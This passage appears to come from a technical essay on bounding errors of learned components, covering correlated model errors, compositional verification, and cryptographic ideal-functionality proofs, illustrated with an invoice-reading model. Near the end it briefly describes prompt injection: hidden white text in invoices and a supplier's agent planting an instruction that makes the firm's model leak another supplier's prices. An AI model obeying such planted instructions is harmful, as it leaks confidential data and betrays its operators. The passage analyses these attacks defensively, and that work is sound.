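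5. Let a probabilistic model checker, a program that computes such probabilities exactly, find the chance of reaching an error state within N steps.

The size of this table doesn't depend on how large the network is. For 30 steps, the calculation takes less than a tenth of a second.

A smaller chain shows how the calculation works. Suppose an aircraft is at the centre, at the edge or off the taxiway. At the centre the network errs with probability 10%, and an error moves the aircraft to the edge. At the edge it errs with probability 30%, and an error takes the aircraft off the taxiway for good, while a correct estimate returns it to the centre. If c and e are the probabilities of being at the centre and at the edge, each step changes them to

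c′ = 0.9c + 0.7e and e′ = 0.1c.

Starting from the centre, the aircraft has left the taxiway with probability 3% after two steps and 22.7% after ten.

The calculation assumes that errors at successive steps are independent once the position is known. Suppose that half of all journeys take place entirely in the dark and the rest in daylight. The network never errs in daylight, but in the dark it errs 20% of the time at the centre and 60% at the edge. A test set with equal numbers of bright and dark images gives the same average error rates as before, 10% and 30%, and so the same chain. The true probability of leaving the taxiway is 6% after two steps and 32.7% after ten, both higher than the chain predicts. After 100 steps the chain gives 94%, but the true figure is 50%, because the daylight journeys never fail. The chain can therefore underestimate or overestimate the risk, so its result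 isn't a safe upper bound.

*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) addresses this with real TaxiNet data, splitting the images into a bright set and a dark set, each with its own confusion matrix. Using a single pooled matrix amounts to assuming that the lighting is drawn afresh at every step. Adding the lighting to the state corrects the chain in the example above, but anything else that persists and affects the errors, such as a dirty lens or a wet surface, has to be added too, and each addition leaves fewer test images per state.

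Small counts are already a problem in the original chain. An aircraft in the far-left band that is pointing straight ahead leaves the taxiway if the controller turns it left. The chain gives this a probability of 0.8% per step. That figure leaves out the chance that the network places the aircraft on the right-hand side, because none of the 398 far-left images led to that mistake. By the rule for clean tests, the mistake's true rate could be as high as 0.75%, which would raise the 0.8% to about 1.3%. Păsăreanu and colleagues also compute confidence intervals, but these leave out transitions that never occurred in the data, and the computation did not get beyond four steps within two hours.

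### Two models that check each other

Independence matters far more when two models do the same job. Suppose the firm runs a second reader on every invoice and pays only if both return the same payee and amount. A wrong payment now requires both readers to make the same mistake. Their error rates are ε₁ = 0.1% and ε₂ = 1%. If the errors are independent, both readers fail on

0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001, or 0.001%

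of invoices, which is one every 200 days. If the better reader only fails where the other one fails too, both fail on 0.1% of invoices, or one every two days. The separate tests cannot distinguish between these cases. The only bound that follows from them is the smaller of the two error rates, which the firm already had before it added the second reader.

Between these extremes, the joint error rate depends on the correlation ρ between the errors:

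Pr[both fail] = ε₁ε₂ + ρ · √(ε₁(1 − ε₁) · ε₂(1 − ε₂)).

The square root is about 0.0031, far larger than the product ε₁ε₂, so a correlation of 0.1 raises the joint error rate to 0.032%, which is 32 times the rate for independent errors.

The models' errors can be correlated even if the models never interact. Let b₁(x) and b₂(x) be the probabilities that the two readers misread invoice x. Even if they err independently on each invoice, the joint error rate over the whole stream is the average of b₁(x) · b₂(x), which exceeds ε₁ε₂ when the same invoices are hard for both. Suppose all errors fall on the 10% of invoices that are poor scans, and the readers misread 1% and 10% of those. Both then fail on 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.01% of all invoices, ten times ε₁ε₂.

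Assuming independence would greatly reduce the testing needed. About 3,000 clean invoices establish the 0.1% bound and about 300 establish the 1% bound, whereas directly testing a joint error rate of 0.001% needs 300,000. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that, for conventional software, experiments cannot justify the independence assumption at the very low failure rates where engineers want to use it, and that subjective arguments are too weak to make it an axiom.

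### Shared errors in programs

*N-version programming* applies mutual checking to ordinary software. Several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority output. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether such versions fail independently.

Students at two American universities wrote 27 Pascal programs from one specification, without discussing the work with each other. Each program used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. To enter the experiment, a program had to pass 200 random test cases, with a different set for each program so that the screening would not remove the same faults from all of them. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the 241 output values from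 each run with those of a heavily tested reference program.

Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, when only about 126 such inputs would be expected if the programs failed independently. Eight programs failed at once on two of the inputs. One program from Virginia and one from California failed together 325 times, when only two joint failures would be expected from their individual failure rates.

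About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. When checking whether three points lie on a line, more than one programmer considered only one of the two possible angles at the chosen point, zero or 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson attribute these faults to gaps in the programmers' knowledge, not to the specification. They caution that the result concerns one application and doesn't show that N-version programming is useless. Some proponents of the method attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that these critics had made inaccurate statements about it.

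*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeats the experiment with AI coding agents, using the same specification, five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 resulting programs, 48 passed the screening. A million inputs produced 429 coincident failures, against 115 expected. The agents' shared faults mostly came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

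Voting still cut failures to about a third. The average program failed on 387 inputs, while the average group of three failed on 131, and 68% of the possible groups never failed. But if the programs had failed independently, the average group would have failed on only about 0.3 inputs, less than a thousandth of the average program's failures.

### Shared errors in language models

A faulty program usually fails on a definite set of inputs, and so does a language model with a systematic error. Models from different companies also learn from overlapping text. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how similar different models' mistakes are. They used the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard and those of 349 models to 12,032 questions from another. For each pair of models, they calculated how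 often the two picked the same wrong option on questions that both got wrong.

When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average on the first leaderboard, compared with a third of the time for random wrong choices. On the second leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even after accounting for company and architecture. A firm that picks the two best readers on the market may therefore get a pair whose mistakes are unusually alike.

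The measurement covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it doesn't give the joint error rate. It is relevant to whether two readers that both fail would return the same wrong value and trigger a payment. A payee and an amount can be wrong in far more ways than a multiple-choice answer, which should make agreement rarer. But an invoice usually contains only a few plausible wrong amounts, such as the subtotal or last month's balance.

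Later work measures the correlation ρ itself. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. On 1,000 items, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. All nine were wrong on 51 items, where independence predicts fewer than one. Kohli expresses the loss as an effective number of independent votes:

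n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1) · ρ), which for k = 9 and ρ = 0.391 gives 2.18.

As the number of models k grows, the effective number of independent votes n_eff approaches 1/ρ, so adding more similar models would never raise it above 2.6. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent voters with the same accuracy would be right 99.99% of the time. An answer counted as right if it matched the majority view of 100 human annotators. The annotators often disagreed, so some of the models' shared errors may be defensible answers.

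Other tests found similar results. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten models that compared pairs of answers had an average error correlation of 0.206, so they provided as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote can't identify which one.

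All these tasks are much harder for the models than reading an invoice, and correlations may differ where errors are rare. If 0.206 applied to the firm's two readers, both would fail on 0.066% of invoices, so the second reader would catch only a third of the first reader's errors. To claim that it catches more, the firm has to run both readers on the same labelled invoices and count how often they return the same wrong answer. The exact binomial bound then applies to the pair as it would to a single component.

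### ScenicProver

Adding up bounds by hand becomes error-prone in a large system with several kinds of evidence. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that adds up the bounds for vehicles, drones and similar machines, and proves that the tool's rules are sound. The tool extends Scenic, a programming language for describing random scenes such as traffic situations.

Users first divide the system into components with declared inputs and outputs. A component can be readable code or a black box. For each component, they write a contract (A, G), made up of an assumption A and a guarantee G, in a temporal logic, which adds words such as "always" and "next" to ordinary conditions. For example, a contract for an emergency brake requires that *always*, if the next distance reading is below a danger threshold, the next throttle signal is full braking. A *trace* is the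 sequence of states in one finite run, and it satisfies the contract if A ⇒ G is true of it.

The tool accepts three kinds of evidence for a contract C. A simulator can run random traces, and the exact binomial bound then gives a lower bound on the probability that C holds from the number of successes. The user can supply a proof in Lean 4, a language for machine-checked mathematics, and the tool assigns probability 1 if the checker accepts the proof and 0 otherwise. The user can also assume a probability and a confidence, for instance based on a manufacturer's specification.

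Whatever its source, evidence is a procedure V that takes a distribution of traces T and a confidence c and returns a number p. The procedure is sound if

Pr[ V(T, c) ≤ Pr[a trace from T satisfies C] ] ≥ c.

Confidence has the same meaning here as in the invoice test. The soundness theorems show that each rule for combining contracts turns sound procedures into a sound procedure. If V₁ returns p₁ for C₁ at confidence c₁, and V₂ returns p₂ for C₂ at confidence c₂, then both contracts hold together with

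probability at least p₁ + p₂ − 1, at confidence c₁ · c₂.

The proof first shows that p₁ and p₂ are both true lower bounds with probability at least c₁ · c₂. This step relies on the tool's assumption that users obtain all their evidence independently. The proof then uses the union bound to show that, if both lower bounds are true, the probability that either contract fails is at most (1 − p₁) + (1 − p₂). If two contracts share test data, c₁ + c₂ − 1 is a safe replacement for c₁ · c₂, and it is only one in a million lower when c₁ and c₂ are both 99.9%.

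A *refinement* rule lets a contract inherit the bound of any stronger contract. The tool's new rule, *weak merge*, covers a component with different evidence for different conditions. If C₁ applies when A₁ holds, and tests cover the remaining cases, the combined bound is

p₁ · Pr[A₁] + p₂ · (1 − Pr[A₁]).

The main case study is a car that must keep at least five metres from the car ahead. It measures the distance with a radar sensor, a laser sensor and a camera system, and uses the median of the three results. The radar's manufacturer guarantees it for cars at least 1.8 metres wide, the laser has a guarantee for weather without rain or snow, and the camera has no guarantee. When the radar and the laser are both accurate to within 0.1 metres, the median is too, however wrong the camera is, because the median of three numbers never lies outside the range between any two of them.

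This argument covers 35% of the random scenes without simulation, so all the testing can go to the other 65%. After eight hours of simulation, the tool certified that the distance estimate is accurate in at least 95.59% of scenes, at 99.9% confidence. The brakes work as specified with an assumed probability of 99%, also at 99.9% confidence, and a Lean proof covers the code that orders the braking. Together this gives

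0.9559 + 0.99 − 1 = 94.59%, at 99.8% confidence.

Without the sensor guarantees, eight hours of simulation yielded only 91.55%, less than the combined method achieved in 15 minutes.

In a second study, a drone flies along a wall in the wind, and the contracts require it to keep a minimum clearance and to approach the wall when it is too far away. The sensors' rated conditions cover 53% of scenes. After eight hours, the bound was 99.81% for the combined method and 99.61% for testing alone, both at 99.9% confidence. No simulated flight failed under either method, so the rule for clean tests explains the difference. At this confidence, the 3 in 3/n becomes 6.9. Testing alone simulated 1,752 flights, and 6.9/1,752 is 0.39%. The combined method simulated 1,738 flights and counted another 1,980 as successes by proof, and 6.9/3,718 is 0.19%. The proofs for the car took significant time to write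 by hand, whereas Claude Code, an AI coding agent, wrote those for the drone in a few minutes. Lean checks the proofs, so relying on them doesn't require trusting the agent.

The figures depend heavily on the assumptions. The calculation assumes that the sensor guarantees hold with probability 1, and the bounds apply to the simulated system, not to a real car. The car study also contains no neural network, since it models the camera's output as the true distance plus random noise. It shows more about how to combine evidence than about how to verify a learned component.

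The combination rule handles the hidden premise by requiring both contracts to hold on the same distribution T, the one that the whole system produces in its environment. This is the right requirement for a feedback loop, but it limits the reuse of evidence. A new controller can take the car into situations that the old one avoided, and the camera's test results from the old T then no longer count. Vin and colleagues say that after a change only the changed components need new tests, but this is true only where the other components have proofs, which cover every trace.

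The firm could use weak merge for its invoices. Suppose 60% arrive as structured data files, which a parser proved correct reads without any model. If the reader's error rate on the other 40% is at most 0.1%, the error rate over all invoices is at most 0.04%. But the 60% figure is for the normal stream of invoices, and a supplier who wants an invoice to reach the model can send a scan.

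## Comparing the real system with an ideal one, and where the model goes

The firm can add up error rates only while invoices keep coming from the distribution it tested, and a supplier can send invoices that don't. For systems that face arbitrary inputs, cryptographers describe an *ideal functionality*, an imagined incorruptible party that does the task exactly as specified, and then prove that nobody who uses or attacks the real system could tell it from the ideal one. *Universally Composable Security* (Canetti 2001, revised several times since) develops a widely adopted form of this method. A model that sometimes misreads invoices can enter such a proof at several points, and what the theorem guarantees depends on where the model enters.

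### A signed payment order

The definition is easiest to follow on a task without a model. The firm's code sends payment orders to the bank over a network that an attacker controls, and signs each order so that the bank can tell it came from the firm.

1. The *ideal functionality* F takes an order m from the firm, records it and shows it to the attacker. When the attacker asks F to deliver m, F checks that m is on record and hands it to the bank. The attacker can therefore read, delay or suppress orders, but cannot alter or invent one.
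2. The *protocol* π is what really runs. The firm sends m with a signature, and the bank accepts m if the signature is valid.
3. The *attacker* A sees every message on the network and can replace it with another.
4. The *environment* E is a program that stands for everything outside the protocol, including users and other software. It chooses the orders, sees which ones the bank accepts, and can exchange messages with the attacker at any time. At the end it outputs 0 or 1, its guess about which world it is in.
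5. The *simulator* S takes the attacker's place in the ideal world. F uses no signatures, so S has to invent them. It generates a signing key of its own, signs each order that F shows it, and presents the result to E as network traffic. When E tries to deliver an order with a signature, S checks the signature and, if it is valid, asks F to deliver the order.

The protocol *realises* F if

for every A there is an S such that, for every E,
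|Pr[E outputs 1 with π and A] − Pr[E outputs 1 with F and S]| is negligible.

The difference between the two probabilities is the *distinguishing advantage*. It is *negligible* if it shrinks faster than the inverse of every polynomial in the security parameter, a number such as key length that sets a cryptographic scheme's strength. All the programs must run in polynomial time.

In the example, E gets different results only if it delivers a valid signature on an order that the firm never sent. The bank accepts such an order in the real world, but F refuses it because F has no record of it. Such a signature is a forgery, so the distinguishing advantage is at most the attacker's chance of forging one, which is negligible for a secure signature scheme.

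### Replacing an ideal part with a real one

Suppose a larger protocol ρ uses F as a subroutine, as a payment system might for all its orders. The composition theorem lets an engineer replace F with any protocol π that realises it. For every attacker against the new system, there is an attacker against the old one such that no environment can tell the two systems apart.

The proof shows that the whole system can fail only if the subroutine does. Suppose some E could tell the two systems apart. We can then build an environment E′ that runs E and the rest of ρ inside itself and sends only the subroutine's inputs outside. If π is outside, E is in effect using the new system, and if F and its simulator are outside, E is using the old one. So E′ can tell π from F, which contradicts the assumption that π realises F.

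This argument needs a definition that covers every environment. E′ passes on whatever ρ produces, so a claim about inputs from D alone would not be enough.

Engineers need numerical bounds for a real system. Canetti also defines an *emulation slack*, a concrete bound on the distinguishing advantage that may depend on the running times of the attacker and the environment. If π₁ emulates π₂ with slack e₁, and π₂ emulates π₃ with slack e₂, then π₁ emulates π₃ with slack e₁ + e₂, by the triangle inequality. Replacing N copies of F one at a time therefore gives a total slack of at most N · e, where e is the slack for replacing one copy, provided that e holds for environments large enough to run the rest of the system.

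A payment system might contain a signature scheme and an encrypted channel, each with a slack of 2⁻⁶⁴, for a combined slack of about 10⁻¹⁹. If it also contains an invoice reader with a slack of 0.39, the total is 0.39, and stronger cryptography cannot reduce it.

Chevalier and Sageloli (2025), in *Diving Deep Into UC*, identify counterexamples and weaknesses in the theorem's proof and propose revised definitions that stay as close as possible to the original structure. The discussion of learned models below uses only that structure, especially the requirement that one simulator work for every environment.

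### When the ideal itself is wrong

The functionality for payment orders, F, has a flaw. Once an order is on record, the attacker can make F deliver it twice, and the bank pays twice. The signed protocol permits the same attack, so it still realises F, and the proof is correct even though the firm loses money. To fix this, F should remove each order from the record after delivering it, and the real protocol then needs serial numbers.

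Published functionalities contain mistakes too. *Are ideal functionalities really ideal?* (Arapinis, Cortier and colleagues, 2025) presents attacks on four of them, from electronic voting, joint computation on secret data, anonymous lotteries and smart metering. Complexity is one cause of such mistakes. *Sound and Fine-grain Specification of Ideal Functionalities* (Garay, Kiayias and Zhou) had earlier cited the functionality for digital signatures, which cryptographers had to revise repeatedly.

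Arapinis and colleagues propose treating a functionality as a protocol and proving things about it with a *security game*, a contest between an attacker and a referee program with a fixed rule for who wins. Whatever they prove about the functionality then carries over to every protocol that realises it. The reason is that an attacker and a referee together form an environment, which outputs 1 when the attacker wins. With slack e,

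Pr[attacker wins against π] ≤ Pr[attacker wins against F] + e,

where the attacker against F is the original one combined with the simulator. The group also repaired the four functionalities and checked the new versions with Squirrel, a proof assistant for security protocols.

For the payment system, an obvious first ideal functionality pays the amount on the invoice to the payee it names. A game based on the firm's security goal shows that this is flawed, because a supplier can win by printing an accomplice's account number on the invoice. The functionality therefore needs a list of vetted accounts, and the firm can learn this before choosing a model.

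None of the works cited here analyses an invoice reader. From here on, the calculations for the payment system are derived from those works' definitions and are not published theorems.

### A functionality that runs the model

Suppose a vendor holds the model. The firm does not want the vendor to see its invoices, and the vendor wants to keep the model's weights (the numbers that training produced) secret. An ideal functionality takes the invoice x from the firm and the weights from the vendor, runs the model, and returns M(x) to the firm alone. Protocols that achieve this perform *secure inference*.

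*SIMC 2.0* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2022) describes a protocol for two parties, a client with an input and a server with a neural network. The protocol computes the network's linear layers with homomorphic encryption, which allows arithmetic on encrypted numbers. It computes the steps between those layers with garbled circuits, which let two parties evaluate a logic circuit without seeing each other's inputs. Earlier researchers showed that a client could reconstruct the network's weights by feeding in altered intermediate values. To prevent this, the protocol tags each intermediate value using a secret number that only the server knows, and the server releases the result only if the tags are consistent.

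The proof covers a client that cheats in any way and a server that follows the protocol but tries to learn the client's input. Correctness here means that the client receives the network's output on the client's input, whether or not that output is right. If M reads €1,240 as €1,420, the ideal functionality also returns €1,420, so the misreading does not increase the distinguishing advantage.

*FALCON* (Wagh, Tople and colleagues, 2020) divides the work among three servers. Even if one server deviates arbitrarily from the protocol, the computation either finishes correctly or stops. The guarantee does not cover poisoned models or attacks that infer training data from the model's answers. Both problems would remain if an incorruptible party ran the model, because that party would run the poisoned model faithfully and give out the same answers.

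The firm can still combine such a proof with its test results. Let the referee in a game draw a labelled invoice from D and declare the attacker the winner if the reading is wrong. Against the functionality, this happens with probability ε, the model's error rate. By the inequality for games,

Pr[wrong reading through the protocol] ≤ ε + e.

The statistical contract applies almost unchanged to encrypted computation, as long as the firm tested the version of the model that the protocol runs. The version matters because these protocols compute with numbers of fixed precision, which can change an output.

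The bound also requires the vendor to use the weights that the firm tested. SIMC 2.0 assumes that the server follows the protocol, but a functionality that accepts any weights would let a dishonest vendor substitute a cheaper model. To prevent this, the vendor would have to commit to the weights before the test. The overhead of secure computation is another limit. The largest network in Wagh and colleagues' experiments had 138 million parameters, far fewer than a large language model.

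A functionality that runs the model is therefore the natural choice when the goal is secrecy. It is suitable for correctness only when combined with a test, and it does not protect against a supplier who writes an invoice to mislead the model.

### A functionality that always reads correctly

The composition theorem applies only if the functionality is an efficient program. Nobody can write a program that reads every invoice correctly, so the functionality cannot simply return the payee and amount stated on the invoice, which is what the firm wants from the model.

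One way around this is to start before the page exists. The supplier gives F a payee, an amount and a page layout, and F passes the payee and amount to the firm. In the real system, the supplier's software prints them on a page x in that layout, and M reads the page. F doesn't have to read anything, and the environment has the correct payee and amount because it chose them.

Let E draw q sets of supplier inputs independently, so that the resulting pages follow D, and output 1 if the firm ever receives a wrong payee or amount. In the ideal world this never happens, and the simulator cannot make it happen because F takes no suggestions. In the real world, all q readings are right with probability (1 − ε)^q. The distinguishing advantage is therefore

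1 − (1 − ε)^q.

At an error rate of 0.1%, this is the 39% chance of at least one misreading among a day's 500 invoices, and it rises to 99.995% for a month's 10,000.

An environment with a bad input built in needs far fewer attempts. If M misreads a page x* with probability b(x*), sending that page once gives an advantage of b(x*). A deterministic model misreads each page either always or never. If its error rate is above zero, some page x* has b(x*) = 1, and sending that one invoice tells the worlds apart with certainty. As with the chosen-input claim, this holds even if nobody has found that page.

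The error rate ε would have to be negligible for M to realise this functionality even on inputs from D. Doubling a key from 128 to 256 bits makes a signature far harder to forge but does not change ε. The firm might let the model grow with the security parameter, but even if doubling the model's size halved its errors, ε would shrink only in inverse proportion to the size, too slowly to be negligible. Even if the model did achieve a negligible error rate, the firm could not verify it, because the 3/n bound from a test with no errors is not negligible for any feasible n.

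Computer scientists often reduce errors by repetition. If a program errs with probability 1/3 on *every* input, the majority answer of k independent runs errs with probability at most e^(−k/18), which is negligible in k. A model has no such error bound that holds for every input. A majority vote drives the error towards zero on pages where the model errs less than half the time, but towards one on pages where it gives the same wrong answer more than half the time.

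Suppose half of the 0.1% comes from random errors and the other half from a layout that M always misreads. Enough repetition removes the random errors but not the other 0.05%, so the advantage over 10,000 invoices is still 99.3%.

Adding random errors to F does not solve the problem either. If F changed each reading with probability 0.1%, E could send the layout that M always misreads and get a correct reading 99.9% of the time in the ideal world.

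An ideal functionality that is always right suits components proven correct for every input, such as the parser for structured invoice files, and their slack can be zero. Using one for the language model assumes a trusted oracle, which is false, so the distinguishing advantage under the definition is large.

### A functionality that lets the attacker choose errors

Cryptographers met a similar difficulty with passwords. An attacker who tries one of 10,000 equally likely PINs succeeds with probability 0.01%, which is not negligible, and no protocol can prevent guessing. *Universally Composable Password-Based Key Exchange* (Canetti, Halevi and colleagues, 2005) includes the guess in the ideal functionality. The attacker in the ideal world may try one password in a session with an honest party and learns whether it was right. Guessing then succeeds equally often in the real and ideal worlds,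 and the remaining advantage in telling them apart can be negligible.

*Fuzzy Password-Authenticated Key Exchange* (2018), by Dupont, Hesse and colleagues, extends this approach to noisy secrets such as iris scans. The ideal functionality gives two parties the same key if their versions of the secret are close enough, and an attacker's guess also succeeds if it is close enough. A program can check closeness, for example by counting the bits that differ. The functionality does not check whether two close scans come from the same eye, so a false match between two people occurs in both the real and ideal systems.

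We have no comparable formula for an invoice reader's errors, but the firm can still set limits that ordinary code can check. Garay and colleagues provide a template in which the attacker proposes each output and a predicate called validate() determines whether the functionality may release it. For payments, the template works as follows.

1. A supplier submits an invoice x, and F shows it to the attacker.
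2. The attacker proposes a payee and an amount.
3. F checks that the payee is the supplier who submitted the invoice, that this supplier is on file, and that the amount is at most €10,000.
4. If all three hold, F pays the amount to the account on file. Otherwise it pays nothing.

In the real system, M makes the proposal and the firm's code performs the same checks. In the ideal system, the simulator runs M on x and proposes the result, so the two systems behave identically and the distinguishing advantage is zero whatever M's error rate. The firm needs to know that its code is correct and that it can reliably identify who submitted each invoice, but it doesn't need to know anything about the model. A supplier who hides white text on a white background in an invoice can still choose the proposal, but he cannot send the money to his accomplice.

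This achieves the security goal, but the correctness guarantee is weak because F lets the attacker turn every €100 invoice into a payment of €10,000. F also reveals the invoice, because the simulator needs it to run M. If the invoices must stay secret, F can run M itself and treat the output as the proposal.

The firm could tighten F by limiting the number of errors. It could start with the functionality that receives the payee and amount from the supplier, and change it to show the page to the attacker and let him replace up to 25 readings a month with wrong ones. The simulator runs M and uses one replacement for each misreading, so the two worlds differ only if M makes a 26th error. With 10,000 invoices from D and an error rate of 0.1%, M is expected to make 10 errors, and the chance of more than 25 is about 0.002%. Allowing 25 errors instead of none reduces the advantage from 99.995% to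 0.002%.

This result holds only for environments that draw invoices from D. A supplier who finds a layout that M always misreads can cause the 26th error with his 26th invoice. The model is worse in this respect than a password protocol, which allows only one guess per session no matter who is attacking, because nothing inside the model limits how often it errs.

### A definition that covers only some environments

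To use the limit of 25 errors, the firm must exclude environments that choose invoices to make the model fail. Backes, Dürmuth, Hofheinz and Küsters (2006), in *Conditional Reactive Simulatability*, showed how to add such a condition to the definition:

for every A there is an S such that, for every E *that satisfies condition C*, the distinguishing advantage is negligible.

Some protocols are secure unless the environment does something that a program can recognise. For example, the usual security definitions for encryption do not cover a message that contains the key used to encrypt it. Applications can easily avoid sending such a message, but the ordinary definition of protocol security includes environments that send one, so a protocol can fail that definition because of something no sensible application does.

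In the proof of the composition theorem, E′ contains the rest of the system, so E′ must satisfy the condition C. An engineer who uses the protocol therefore has to prove that the surrounding system never violates C, whatever that system's users and attackers do. If the proof succeeds, the complete system can be secure without any condition. Backes and colleagues also treat systems in which two parts each behave properly only as long as the other does.

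Canetti's framework already allows a mild restriction on the environment. A proof may limit which identities the environment can use when it calls a protocol, and the composition theorem then applies only to larger protocols whose callers use those identities. A tighter limit makes the proof easier but the protocol harder to use.

*Security Definitions for Hash Functions* (Jost and Maurer, 2018) restricts the context instead. It starts from *indifferentiability*, which uses a simulator to compare a component with an ideal one, such as a hash function with a random function. No concrete hash function can replace a random function in every protocol, as pathological constructions in the random-oracle model show. *Context-restricted indifferentiability* therefore guarantees the replacement only within a stated set of protocols that honest parties run. An engineer who relies on the guarantee must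 show that their protocol is in that set.

For the invoice reader, C would be that every invoice is drawn independently from D. If C holds and the error rate is at most 0.1%, the functionality that allows 25 errors a month has a slack of about 0.002%. The 0.1% bound comes from a test, so the theorem is also subject to the test's confidence level.

The duty to enforce C is the weak point. Code can check whether an invoice has a valid signature or a familiar layout, but not whether it came from D, because an attacker can send a page that an honest supplier might also have sent. The firm's measurements of new layouts give warnings, but they don't let the code enforce the condition.

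The firm can ensure that the test distribution matches the distribution in use when its own code selects the inputs at random. Suppose an auditor wants the model to reread invoices from last year's archive of 120,000, and the code draws them at random. Dishonest suppliers may have written some of these invoices, but they did so before the draw and cannot influence it. If the firm tests the model on a separate random sample from the same archive, the two distributions are the same by construction.

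For incoming invoices, C remains an assumption about suppliers. It is reasonable for the correctness goal in ordinary business but useless for the security goal. If the firm only wants to know how many payments will be wrong, the binomial calculation gives the same 0.002% without a simulator. A simulation proof is worth the work when the firm wants to use the reader as a component in a larger cryptographic proof.

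### A model inside an honest or corrupted party

Cryptographic proofs usually divide parties into honest ones, which follow the protocol, and corrupted ones, which the attacker controls. A proof about AI agents (programs in which a language model plans and carries out steps) can use the same division and treat the model as part of a party.

*MAGIQ* (Avizheh, Mallick and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents that exchange messages on behalf of their owners. Each owner decides which agents their own agent may contact, how many sessions it may have, how many messages it may send per session and how long it may remain active. A central provider keeps the register of agents and checks the contact lists.

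Hash chains enforce the message limit. To allow five messages, the agent picks a starting value s₀ and applies a hash function five times to get s₅, and the owner signs s₅ together with the number 5. Each message reveals the preceding value in the chain, starting with s₄. The receiver can check that hashing s₄ gives s₅, but cannot compute s₄ from s₅. The fifth message reveals s₀, which leaves no value for a sixth. When the two agents in a session have different limits, the smaller one applies.

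Avizheh and colleagues prove that the protocol realises functionalities for registration, authorisation, sessions between two agents, and sessions between one coordinating agent and several others. They cover message confidentiality and integrity, authentication of both sides, attribution of each message to an agent and its owner, and the limits that owners set. The proof relies on ideal versions of a secure channel, a certificate authority, a clock and a random hash function. It also assumes that owners are trustworthy and that the provider follows the protocol. The attacker can take over agents only before the protocol starts.

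In tests with three newer models, the cryptography and coordination added only 0.176 seconds per task to the 7 to 30 seconds the language model took.

The paper assumes that agents have "trusted direct access to an LLM engine". Its functionalities do not require the engine's output to be right. Suppose a supplier's agent asks the firm's agent about an overdue invoice and hides an instruction in the message. The firm's model follows the instruction and replies with another supplier's prices. The reply is encrypted, correctly attributed, within the message limit and addressed to an authorised contact. The ideal functionality would deliver it in the same way, so the leak breaks none of the properties the theorem guarantees.

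The firm could allow for such failures by counting its own agent as corrupted. A corrupted agent may do anything at any point, so this covers every possible output of the model. The contact lists and message limits still hold if the supplier's agent is honest. But that agent probably contains a language model too, and if both agents count as corrupted, MAGIQ doesn't guarantee its session limits.

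Treating the agent as corrupted also assumes too much damage. Corruption gives the adversary the agent's secret keys, but a misled model may never have had access to them. If the keys and counters are in ordinary code that the model cannot read or change, we can treat the code as the honest party and the model as part of the environment, which supplies the messages that the code sends.

Avizheh and colleagues do not divide the agent this way, and their functionalities would need to accept each message as an input. But an honest party must already follow the protocol for any inputs the environment gives it, so a proof with this division would guarantee that contact lists and message limits hold even between two misled models. The models would still determine the content of the messages. The division therefore suits goals that depend on who may do what and how often, while tests are needed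 to check whether a model reads its input correctly.

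## Predictions that a fixed set of tests cannot tell from real outcomes

Requiring the firm's model to match a functionality that always reads correctly is too strict. If a component outputs the probability that each reading is wrong, it can be held to a weaker standard. *Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020) requires only that no test in a fixed class can tell real outcomes apart from outcomes drawn using those probabilities.

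### Real and simulated outcomes

Suppose the firm adds a *predictor* p̃ to its payment system. Given an invoice i and the model's reading of it, the predictor outputs p̃(i), an estimated probability that the reading is wrong. Ordinary code then decides whether to pay at once or send the invoice to a clerk. The real outcome o* is 1 if the reading is wrong and 0 if it is right. The simulated outcome õ is 1 with probability p̃(i) and 0 otherwise.

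A test T receives an invoice and one outcome, real or simulated, and outputs 0 or 1. The predictor is *outcome indistinguishable* with error ε if

for every test T in the class: |Pr[T(i, o*; p̃) = 1] − Pr[T(i, õ; p̃) = 1]| ≤ ε.

In both probabilities, the invoice i is drawn from D. The left side is a distinguishing advantage, as in a simulation proof, except that the test cannot choose i and there is no simulator.

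If the reader is deterministic, the true probability p*(i) of a wrong reading is always 0 or 1, so a prediction of 2% is not correct for any invoice. It can still pass if no test in the class can pick out invoices with a noticeably different error rate. Dwork and colleagues describe an extreme case where half of all outcomes are 1 and half are 0, in a pattern that no efficient program can detect. Predicting 1/2 every time then passes every efficient test. They also examine a stricter definition that compares the predictor p̃ with p* directly. They show that when p* is nearly always 0 or 1, one simple test under this definition rejects every predictor that is not close to p*. Learning a predictor that is close to p* is often impossible.

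The error ε has to be small compared with the probability of the event being predicted. If the invoice reader errs on 0.1% of invoices, a predictor that always answers 0 gives outcomes that differ from the real ones on only those invoices. It therefore passes every possible test at ε = 0.1%, even though it gives the firm no information about the reader's errors.

### Four levels of access

Tests can differ in how much access they have to the predictor. Dwork and colleagues illustrate this with a medical board that audits a program that predicts five-year survival.

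1. With *no access*, the board gets a patient's file and an outcome.
2. With *sample access*, it also gets the program's prediction for that patient.
3. With *oracle access*, it can query the program about any other patient, real or invented.
4. With *code access*, it can read the program itself.

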